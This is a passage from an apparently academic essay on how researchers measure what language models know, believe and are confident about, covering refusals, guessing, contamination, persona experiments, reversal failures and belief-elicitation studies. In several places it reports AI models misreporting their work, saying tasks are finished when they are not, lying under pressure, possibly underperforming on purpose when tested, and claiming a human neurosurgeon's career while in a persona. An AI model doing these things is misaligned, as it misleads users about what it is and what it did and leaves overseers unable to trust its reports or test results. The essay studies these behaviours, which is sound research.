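which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and with a threshold of 0.9 it costs 9. Kalai and colleagues intend this mainly to make tests fairer to models that admit uncertainty. It would also let an investigator vary a model's incentive to answer while leaving its knowledge alone. An answer that the model still gives at a threshold of 0.9 is better evidence than one it gives only when mistakes cost nothing, provided that the model takes the instruction into account.

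The formula for the three invented models assumed that refusing has nothing to do with knowing, which can lead to large errors. A model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and declines exactly the questions it doesn't know would be right 60 per cent of the time and decline the other 40 per cent. The formula would give $w = 0.60$ and therefore $k \times h = 1$, so we would wrongly conclude that the model knew everything. An investigator therefore has to find out whether a model refuses more often when it doesn't know the answer.

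Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, first let a model decline any question, then ask it the declined questions again with instructions that don't allow it to decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 45 questions out of 100 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 40. When it has to answer those 40, it gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Its refusals hid 10 correct answers, some of which may be lucky guesses. The model was also fairly good at choosing which questions to decline, because it got three quarters of them wrong, compared with a quarter of those it chose to answer.

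Pan and colleagues use counts like these to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and an index of 0 means the two probabilities are unrelated. They can't observe them directly, so they assume a standard statistical model of how the two vary together and find the correlation that best fits the counts.

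Refusals in the 16 models tested tracked errors only partly. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the five models with separately reported figures averaged 0.48. Their average fell to 0.32 on a set that included texts without the answer, and to 0.24 on one that included texts that contradicted themselves. Telling a model to be more cautious made it decline more questions but hardly improved its choice of which ones to decline. More accurate models were not reliably better at choosing, and the company that made a model predicted this better than the model's accuracy did. So a refusal is weak evidence of ignorance, and its strength depends a lot on the model.

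Another approach is to ask questions whose answers the model can't know. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions, a quarter of them about invented people, places and other things. Other questions were about recent events, obscure facts, or documents with the relevant figure removed. For an invented person, $k$ is zero, so a confident biography shows only the model's willingness to make something up.

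The 14 models in Şenol and colleagues' main analysis differed greatly in how often they declined or hedged. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86 per cent of its responses and GPT-4o mini in 27.5 per cent. Nearly all the models could find a figure once the researchers had put it back in the document, so inability to read the documents doesn't explain the difference. The researchers make no claim about what the models know internally, which is wise, especially for the obscure facts. The models gave unqualified correct answers to nearly 24 per cent of the questions about obscure facts, so some of the refusals in that group probably hid knowledge too.

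A model asked how confident it is can answer a different question from the one the investigator had in mind. Researchers in one study asked models for a confidence rating after each response, and told them to report 0 if they had not given an answer. Depending on the model, only 7 to 80 per cent of the ratings after a refusal were 0. Two Claude models usually reported figures such as 0.95 instead, perhaps rating their confidence that declining was right. Someone who took those figures at face value would think the models were almost certain of answers they had not given.

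### Assigned roles

A model that an operator has given a role can answer falsely without lying or being unwilling to talk. When an actor playing Napoleon says he was born in Corsica, this doesn't show whether the actor knows his own birthplace. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested models on the fact that they are AI systems, which chat models state very readily.

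Diep gave sixteen models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, and asked each model four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in 36 per cent of their responses when they had a professional role, compared with more than 99 per cent when they had none. In the neurosurgeon role, some described medical school, a residency and thousands of operations.

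In a second experiment, Diep kept the role of neurosurgeon and changed the instructions:

| Instruction | Responses that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| Original role | 22.7% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |
| Role described as roleplaying | 12.4% |

The experiment fits the idea of a masked disposition well. Adding one sentence nearly tripled the rate without removing the role, so the low rate in the original role was not due to a general inability to say "I am an AI". The general appeal to honesty failed, perhaps because the models took it to mean that they should be honest neurosurgeons. An investigator who had tried only that appeal might have concluded that the models had no masked disposition.

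The successful instruction also raised the rate by more than 10 percentage points in only twelve of the sixteen models, and the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. An instruction that reveals a disposition in one model may do nothing in another, so it would be a mistake to assume, when comparing two models' knowledge, that the same prompt removes the same obstacles in both.

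There are two reasons for caution about these results. The questions did not ask whether the model was an AI, so a model that did not mention being one was not always denying it. The instruction that worked was also somewhat leading, because it hinted that the neurosurgeon had a "true nature" to reveal. The models probably did not get the idea only from this hint, given their responses when they had no assigned role. But for a less familiar fact, a helpful instruction could easily supply the answer it was meant to bring out.

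### Measuring belief without presuming honesty

One objection to the MASK test is that it is circular. Lying means saying something you don't believe, so we can't tell whether a model has lied until we know what it believes. Ren and colleagues find this out by asking the model neutral questions, which works only if it answers honestly. If a model told the same lie in every neutral answer, they would record the lie as its belief. If pressure then made it tell the truth, they would count the truth as a lie. A model might also do badly on purpose whenever it thought it was being tested, and then even its neutral answers would understate what it knew.

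Repeating the question doesn't solve this, because a competent liar also gives consistent answers. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often, but this is better evidence that the models' answers are stable than that they are sincere. They also gave GPT-4o a pressure prompt, then removed the pressure and asked whether its previous answer had been honest. Excluding evasive responses, its reports agreed with the researchers' verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. The agreement is striking, but the reports are also answers from the model, so we have to presume that they are honest too.

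Comparing a model's neutral answers with known facts provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's sincerity. The neutral answers were mostly right, and a model that had no idea of the US poverty rate would be very unlikely to arrive at 11.4 per cent by lying about it. If a model gives that figure in neutral conditions and a false one under pressure, it is much more likely to have concealed the truth under pressure than to have believed the false figure and lied in neutral conditions.

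This reply is weaker for true-or-false statements, since a model with no information would get half of them right by chance. It also doesn't help when the neutral answer is wrong. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney in neutral conditions and Melbourne under pressure. Neither answer is correct, so accuracy gives us no reason to think the model believes either one.

In the examples where an operator privately supplies the fact, Ren and colleagues assume that the model believes what the operator told it, rather than asking the model what it believes. This also breaks the circle, but it depends on the model having believed the operator.

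The objection is strongest against someone who treats a single neutral answer as a direct reading of a belief. It is weaker against dispositionalists and interpretationists, because they look for a belief in a wide pattern of behaviour, and a lie in answer to one question would usually fit badly with the rest of the pattern. We judge our colleagues' honesty similarly, by comparing what they say with what they seem to think, although much of our evidence for what they think is what they say. Measurements of a model's internal activity may offer a further check, but they have problems too.

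All of this treats honesty as a single quantity that a model has more or less of. Some researchers argued in 2026 that models are not dishonest in the way people are. Models exaggerate what they have achieved, say that a task is finished when it isn't, and exploit loopholes in ways that users would reasonably call dishonest. But while people caught cheating often become defensive or tell more lies to cover it up, a model tends to admit the fault, apologise and then do the same thing again. Its behaviour looks dishonest each time, but it doesn't seem to have a lasting aim of deceiving anyone.

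Experiments on medium-sized models gave this view some support. The researchers trained the models on examples of the models' own reasoning, some of which led to false conclusions. This generally did not make them more dishonest about other subjects, and training them on reasoning that led to true conclusions had nearly the same effects. The result may not hold for larger models, or for agents that pursue a goal over a long period and could gain from concealment. However, Diep also cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

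If models' dishonesty varies as much between situations as this suggests, an investigator probably need not worry that a model is concealing what it knows about geography as part of a general plan to deceive. But she can't measure $h$ in one situation and use it in all the others. A model that lies in 40 per cent of press statements may be perfectly honest about capital cities. Another may write honest press statements but still agree with a user who is sure that Australia's capital is Sydney. The investigator has to look for whatever might be distorting the answers to her own questions, then remove it and ask them again.

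## Correct answers without knowledge

A model can also answer a question correctly without knowing the answer. It may guess correctly, pick up a hint in the question, remember the test item from its training text, or repeat something the user has just told it. An investigator who looks only at the score will then credit the model with too much knowledge. To avoid this, she has to change the test so that none of these methods helps.

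### Guessing

The effect of guessing is easiest to estimate on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows a proportion $k$ of the answers and picks at random among $n$ options whenever it doesn't know. Its proportion of correct answers, $c$, will be

$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the standard correction for guessing. For a model that gets 70 per cent right with four options,

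$$k = \frac{c - 1/n}{1 - 1/n} = \frac{0.70 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.60$$

Out of 100 questions, the model knew the answers to 60 and guessed at 40, getting ten of the guesses right by chance. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses an equivalent method that deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer when there are four options. The 30 wrong answers then take ten points off the score of 70, which again leaves 60. *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies.

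The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among all the options. Suppose instead that a model knows 40 answers and can rule out two wrong options in each of the other 60 questions. It will guess half of those correctly and also score 70, so the correction credits it with knowing 20 answers too many. The correction can also credit a model with too few answers if the wrong options are tempting. A model that knows 70 answers and always picks a tempting wrong option in the other 30 questions gets none right by luck, but the correction still subtracts ten points.

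An open question removes most of the benefit of guessing, since hardly anyone would answer "Canberra" by chance. Repeating a multiple-choice question may not reveal guessing, because a model set to output its most probable word will make the same guess every time. Shuffling the options between attempts at least exposes a model that chooses by position.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a very simple method that picks the option whose representation inside a language model is closest to the question's. The method scored 33.97 per cent on 3,842 test questions, compared with 25.04 per cent expected from random guessing. By the correction, the method "knew" about 12 per cent of the answers. The representations may well contain some medical information, but correct options may also just tend to resemble their questions in wording. The correction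 can't distinguish these explanations because it allows only for random guesses.

### Cues and remembered test items

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions correctly by tapping his hoof. He stopped tapping in response to a slight change in his questioner's posture when he reached the right number, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Language models can also answer correctly by using cues, which are usually in the text. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the correct option is often the longest, because the person who wrote it took care to make it strictly true.

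The medical study controls for such cues by pairing each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on the question should then pick the option marked correct no more often than chance. If it does better, the options themselves reveal the answer, and the investigator should rewrite them to match in length and style. She could also replace the correct option with "None of the above" to detect a model that only chooses whatever looks most familiar.

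Correct answers that a model remembers from seeing the test item are harder to classify. If a model learned from a quiz website that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it learned the fact in an ordinary way. But a remembered answer is misleading when the question is meant to test something else, such as reasoning. For example, a pupil who remembers that the answer to question seven is 57 hasn't shown that she can add.

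In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), researchers asked models whether rewriting a program had broken it or changed what it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in 225 of 226 cases. But some of the bugs had been public since 2005, and the researchers warn that the score does not rule out that the model had seen them in training.

The best control is to use items that didn't exist when the model was trained. If that is impractical, an investigator can change the names, numbers or wording of old ones. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a software service will respond after a change to it. In a copy of 210 test cases, researchers replaced the names that programmers had given to parts of the code. Kimi K2.5 scored 2.7 percentage points lower on the responses affected by the change to the service, so familiar names seem to have contributed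 only a little to its score. The model could still have relied on its memory of similar programs, because renaming doesn't change the code's structure.

### What the model knew and what it was told

When the prompt contains the answer, a correct reply shows only that the model can find it there. The obvious control is to delete the answer from the prompt and ask again. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used this control to build a large set of examples. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether three small models could supply each name without the passage. The models succeeded roughly half the time. If a model knew the name, the researchers removed it from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If the model failed in all three wordings they tried, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

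Probes trained on the models' internal activity distinguished names the models remembered from names they read, with scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave some clues, but not nearly enough to explain the probes' scores. The models' internal activity evidently differs between remembering and reading, but this doesn't show that a model can report the difference.

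In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied four models' reports of where their answers came from. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question, and told it to follow the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what the model knew. They then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Asked for the capital of France after reading that it was Tokyo, a model would answer "Tokyo" and name the document as its source. After reading a sentence about snow on the hills, it would answer "Paris" and name its own knowledge. In nearly all conditions, at least 92 per cent of runs produced both the expected answer and the expected report.

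A model might produce these reports just by rereading the document and checking whether the answer is there. To test this, the researchers deleted or replaced the document after the model had answered, and none of the reports changed. A model also keeps intermediate results for each word in a cache, which it uses when processing later words. The researchers copied the cached results for the question and answer from a run in which the document contained the answer into a run in which it did not. The model then named the document as its source in every case, although the question, answer and document in that run had not changed.

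These reports therefore depend on something left over from answering. This is more encouraging than the finding that models' judgements about grammar predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a similar model. But Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that models' reports about their sources are reliable in general. The trace in the cache may also record only that a supporting document was present, not that the model used it.

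A model can name the document as its source even when it already knew the answer. For example, a model that reads that the capital of France is Paris, and then answers "Paris", names the document even though it would have given the same answer without it. To find out whether it already knew, we still have to ask the question without the document.

### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

Even a correct answer that comes from the model's own training may be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand things in ways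 that people don't, they could pass the same exam without understanding the subject.

To state this exactly, let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that marks every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if

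$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ but } f \neq f^*$$

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a rhyme that fitted it, then recognised that its attempt did not rhyme.

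The failure rates averaged 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The classification figure is twice the actual error rate of about 27.5 per cent, and the doubling is equivalent to the correction for guessing. With two options, a model that knows a proportion $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest gets $(1-k)/2$ of them wrong, so doubling its error rate gives $1-k$, the proportion it doesn't know. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the doubling looks like a way to inflate the numbers, and it also halves the figures for writing and editing. But Mancoridis and colleagues report doubling only the classification figure, so the models did fail about 40 per cent of the time on writing and editing.

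The post's other main objection, that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, is more serious. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so we can't tell how much of the gap is peculiar to language models. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, since the examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. But even if people had the same gap, a correct definition would still be weak evidence that a model can use the concept.

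A model that fails to apply a concept may still understand it. For example, a model receives text as tokens rather than sounds, which may make it harder to rhyme even if it understands what a rhyme is. GPT-4o recognised that its attempt had failed, which is some evidence that it understood the concept.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on the leading models of 2026, but researchers have found similar gaps elsewhere. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines how models reason about what other people know. A model might recognise that a shopper can't see the mould inside a sealed packet of biscuits, yet predict that she will put the packet back. On one set of stories, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on such applied questions than on recognising what the characters knew. A Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on recognition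 and 27.5 per cent on the applied questions. Different prompting closed part of the gap, which suggests that some of the failures masked abilities the models had.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step were better at solving mathematical problems than at noticing flaws in an argument that reached the right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the others, so the weakness may be shrinking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven", which fits these results better than the claim that they understand nothing.

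### AI proofs of open problems

The clearest cases in which a model could not have remembered the answer come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company as saying that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, accompanied by a version verified by the proof-checking program Lean. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture says, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough.

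No proof of the conjecture existed, so the model could not have reproduced one from its training text or its prompt. A model could easily have guessed that the conjecture was true, since there were only two options, but not a long proof in which every step has to be right. A hint about whether the conjecture was true would not have supplied the steps either. Even Block's machine could not have produced the proof, because its programmers would have had to find it first. The model no doubt used a great deal of mathematics that it remembered, as mathematicians do.

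Proving the theorem doesn't settle whether the model *knows* it. The theorem is true, and a proof is the best reason anyone could have for accepting it, but the proof alone doesn't show that the model believes it. A program that generated random strings until Lean accepted one would in principle find a proof too, without believing anything. That would take far too long to be a realistic explanation of what the model did, but it shows that we need other evidence of belief, such as whether the model relies on the theorem when it works on related problems.

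It is also unclear how long any such knowledge lasts. A fresh copy of the same model, without access to the proof, would presumably still describe the conjecture as open, because its training text did. Stich's view that speakers work out judgements of grammar on the spot fits this model well. The model had the capacity to find out whether the conjecture was true, and if it came to know the theorem, it did so while working on the problem.

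Mathematicians disagree more about understanding. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, found the paper "horribly written" and full of confusing citations, but also found a completely new kind of code in it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, which they think AI proofs fail to do.

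That may be a good reason to want better proofs, but we can't infer much from it about whether the model understood its own proof, because brilliant people sometimes write badly about things they understand. Moshkovitz also reports that when she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a precise statement about one part of the construction, it put one together from claims scattered across the paper. This suggests that a model can do more with such a proof than repeat it, although Astra may not be the model that found the proof.

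A good test would ask the model to work on its proof. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) compares proofs with computer programs and describes studying how programmers understand software from recordings of them thinking aloud as they maintained it. A mathematician could likewise weaken one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model which step fails and whether it can be repaired. If the model could answer many such questions, it would be hard to argue that it had only produced a correct string of symbols. Success would still be evidence only about this area of mathematics, and the same model might be much worse at judging whether someone on Reddit is overreacting.

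### Luck

A true answer that stays the same however we ask may still not be knowledge. Philosophers often use the example of a woman who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes it is three o'clock, and it is, but she doesn't know the time. If she looked at the clock again, she would get the same answer, but she would still be right only by luck.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each. The 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 54.4 per cent of the time overall, and 90.8 per cent of the time when it gave the same date for all 32 wordings, so its consistency was good evidence of accuracy. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people, but only one was correct.

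Falcon's one correct date was stable, but it seems wrong to say that the model knew it, because the process that produced it also produced 19 false dates just as consistently. Jacomy and Borra therefore hold that models show a capacity to know only when we can exclude luck. An investigator can often do this by asking about similar cases. For example, a model that assumed a country's capital is never its largest city might reliably name Canberra and Ottawa, but it would get France wrong.

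This check fails if the luck occurred earlier, in the training text. Suppose the only page about an obscure composer was written by someone who had the composer's birthday wrong but mistyped it as the right date. A model trained on that page might give the correct date however the question is worded, and be equally accurate about other composers. Nothing in its output would distinguish this lucky answer from the rest, so we would have to trace the answer to its source to discover the luck. Most philosophers would say that a person who got the date from the same page didn't know the composer's birthday either.

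## Whether a model's answers agree enough to express a belief

If a model keeps changing its answer to a question, we may doubt that it has any belief on the matter. This doubt comes before the question of whether a consistent answer is right only by luck. Anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour needs a stable pattern to start from. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital but says "Sydney" whenever the question begins differently. Dispositionalists cannot credit it with a disposition to answer "Canberra", and interpretationists cannot explain both answers by the same belief.

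### Answers that change with the wording

Rewording a question often changed an early language model's answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave several models incomplete sentences such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", which a consistent model should complete with the same television network. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching completions for 61.1 per cent of the pairs of wordings. It was right 48.1 per cent of the time on the standard wording, but it was right on every wording for only 29.5 per cent of the facts. For comparison, a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question was perfectly consistent and right 23.1 per cent of the time.

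In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 13 later models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family. They had a model reword questions about facts and mathematics, and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. They also removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so it could not explain differences between their answers.

Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a set of short factual questions, each worded in different ways. For 29.7 per cent of the questions its results were mixed, for example right in one wording and wrong in another. The gains and losses cancelled out in the overall score, which was 38.3 per cent with the original wordings and 38.4 per cent when the researchers took the most frequent result across all the wordings of each question.

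Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were steadier. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also studies questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording but not in an equivalent one, and suggests that in these cases the model may have the knowledge but fail to give a stable answer. The most recent evidence, from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), concerns decisions rather than facts. It found no statistically reliable change in four models' overall choices when a prompt was reworded. That is encouraging, but GPT-4.1's overall score hardly changed either.

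Faghih and colleagues propose two limits on how much a model knows when its answers change with the wording of a question. The upper limit counts the questions it gets right in at least one wording, and the lower limit counts those it gets right in all of them. Both limits can be badly off. A model that guesses afresh on each of eight wordings of a yes-or-no question will get at least one right with probability $1 - (1/2)^8$, or 99.6 per cent, without knowing anything. A model that knows the answer but slips on 5 per cent of wordings will get all eight right only $0.95^8$, or 66 per cent, of the time.

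Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write their own rewordings before answering, and six then gave more correct answers. They take this as a sign that the models had recovered hidden knowledge. Some of the improvement looks more like greater willingness to answer. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent because it declined far fewer questions. The proportion of attempted questions it got right fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

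### Facts that models could recall in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a stranger kind of instability. When asked about the parents of a thousand celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79 per cent of the time. When given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son was.

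Far more has been written about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so Berglund and colleagues repeated the test with invented people. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then gave it descriptions and asked for names. When the training sentences put the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When they put the name first, it never gave the right name, and assigned that name no higher a probability than a random one.

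A model's failure to reverse a fact it learned in training seems to count against the claim that it believed what it had read, because "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Barrington" seem to express the same belief. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order in the training data and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data.

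Current models can also get round the problem by thinking before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and concludes that the leading ones have stored nearly all the facts tested but cannot always recall them. Thinking let models recover 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they could not produce directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The paper compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. That seems fair, since we don't say that people in that state have forgotten the word. People also find it easier to translate out of a foreign language than into it. A model that needs time to work backwards from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise may still believe that she is his mother.

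### Five measurements of the same confidence

We should expect some instability in the answers of anyone who is unsure, so it would help to know how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model 75 per cent confident generally mean it literally, as a statement about the model's state of mind. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have them, the usual methods may fail to measure them, in which case most published figures are false.

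Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we ask a model how confident it is and it writes "95%". We then ask it a hundred times who directed the film, and it names Fincher 80 times and Quentin Tarantino 20 times, which suggests 80 per cent. Finally, we ask whether Fincher directed it and look up the probabilities the model gives to the first word of its reply:

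| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Absolutely | 0.10 |
| Probably | 0.15 |
| No | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

"Yes" alone gives 50 per cent. "Absolutely" means the same thing here, and including it gives 60 per cent. If we count only words that affirm or deny the claim, we get

$$\frac{0.50 + 0.10}{0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20} = 0.75$$

We now have five figures for one model's confidence in one claim, ranging from 50 to 95 per cent. The last three leave out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 15 per cent chance of "Probably" with a 50 per cent chance of "Yes".

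A problem with repeated sampling is that the same model gives different results at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that makes improbable words more or less likely to appear. When there are two possible answers, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. If the model names Fincher 80 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 16 to 1, and it names him 94 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2 they become 2 to 1, and it names him 67 per cent of the time.

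Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but they see no reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. People's answers don't work this way. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that Fincher directed the film will name him every time, because he is their best guess.

### One hidden value behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each response as an imperfect measurement of one hidden value, the model's degree of belief. They test whether that value predicts the model's other responses.

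Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three tasks. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

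The models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 set a standard for the decision in three different ways, of which these are examples:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
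- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as an unnecessary screening.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

The three should lead to the same decision. If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet is worth taking when $4p - (1 - p) > 0$, or $p > 0.20$. The costs give the same threshold.

For each case, let $z$ be the hidden value, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of a "yes" to decision prompt $j$, written $P_j$, depends on $z$ as follows:

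$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1 - P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend only on the prompt, and $z$ depends only on the patient. Suppose $\alpha = 4.16$ and $\beta = 3$ for the first prompt in the list. A model with a hidden value of 0.10 would then choose screening 8 per cent of the time, one with 0.20 half the time, and one with 0.30 about 83 per cent of the time. A larger $\beta$ would make the switch at 0.20 sharper.

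Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive means that a stronger belief in the disease always makes screening more likely. Without some restriction like this, the method would find a "belief" behind any behaviour, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers. If we also assume that the model's numerical estimates average out at $z$, we can read the hidden value as a probability.

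Smolin and Wilder estimated the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood questions alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

The main score for the predictions was AUC, the area under the curve, or a generalization of it. Suppose a model chooses to screen 30 patients out of 100. Pairing each of them with each of the other 70 makes 2,100 pairs. The AUC is the proportion of these pairs in which the predicted chance of screening was higher for the patient the model chose to screen. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. An AUC of 0.90 means the prediction ranked 1,890 of the 2,100 pairs correctly. The AUC measures how well the hidden value predicts the model's decisions, and doesn't depend on whether the patients are ill.

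Smolin and Wilder summarise the result for the most capable models as an AUC above 0.90, though their detailed scores for highly capable models range from 0.8 to 0.95. The hidden value accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' responses, and adding a second one made no detectable difference. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate for a task, or a way of setting the standard, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the formula. This is impressive because a formula that only captured the quirks of one set of prompts should have failed on another.

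Weaker models did much worse. Their decisions tended to follow the hidden value, but loosely, and they were often more reluctant to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder point out that such a model may still have a single degree of belief. Suppose it reports a probability of 25 per cent but declines a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 20 per cent. If it accepts the bet whenever it reports a probability above 30 per cent, its bets don't match its reported probabilities but are perfectly predictable from them, like the readings of a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model whose standards they illustrate, hardly had this problem.

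The study also partly answers Keeling and Street, who did not trust a model's own report of its confidence. For the best models, one numerical estimate had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses combined. Keeling and Street could reply that they were asking about a real mental state that causes behaviour, and that a number can predict behaviour without measuring one. Smolin and Wilder agree that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their results are better evidence for what Chalmers calls quasi-belief, which requires only that we can interpret a model's behaviour as that of a believer.

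A simple risk calculator shows why the sceptic has a point. Imagine a program that computes a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and blood pressure, reports it when asked, and compares it with whatever threshold the prompt sets. It would do extremely well on the kidney task, because all its answers depend on one number. Yet few people would say it believed anything about the patient. It uses the number for 13 decisions, but they are all versions of the same decision, and Evans thought a belief must serve many distinct projects.

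All 16 prompts also concern the same claim, so the study does not test whether a model's beliefs about different claims fit together. In one of the Werewolf games, seven players remain, two of them werewolves. A player who knows he is not a werewolf should give the other six probabilities of being one that add up to two. Smolin and Wilder asked about only one player in each case, so a model could do well on their test and still give every other player a high probability of being a werewolf. We also can't learn much from their results about stored facts such as Australia's capital, because the models formed these judgements from information in the prompt.

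### Stated reasons and actual choices

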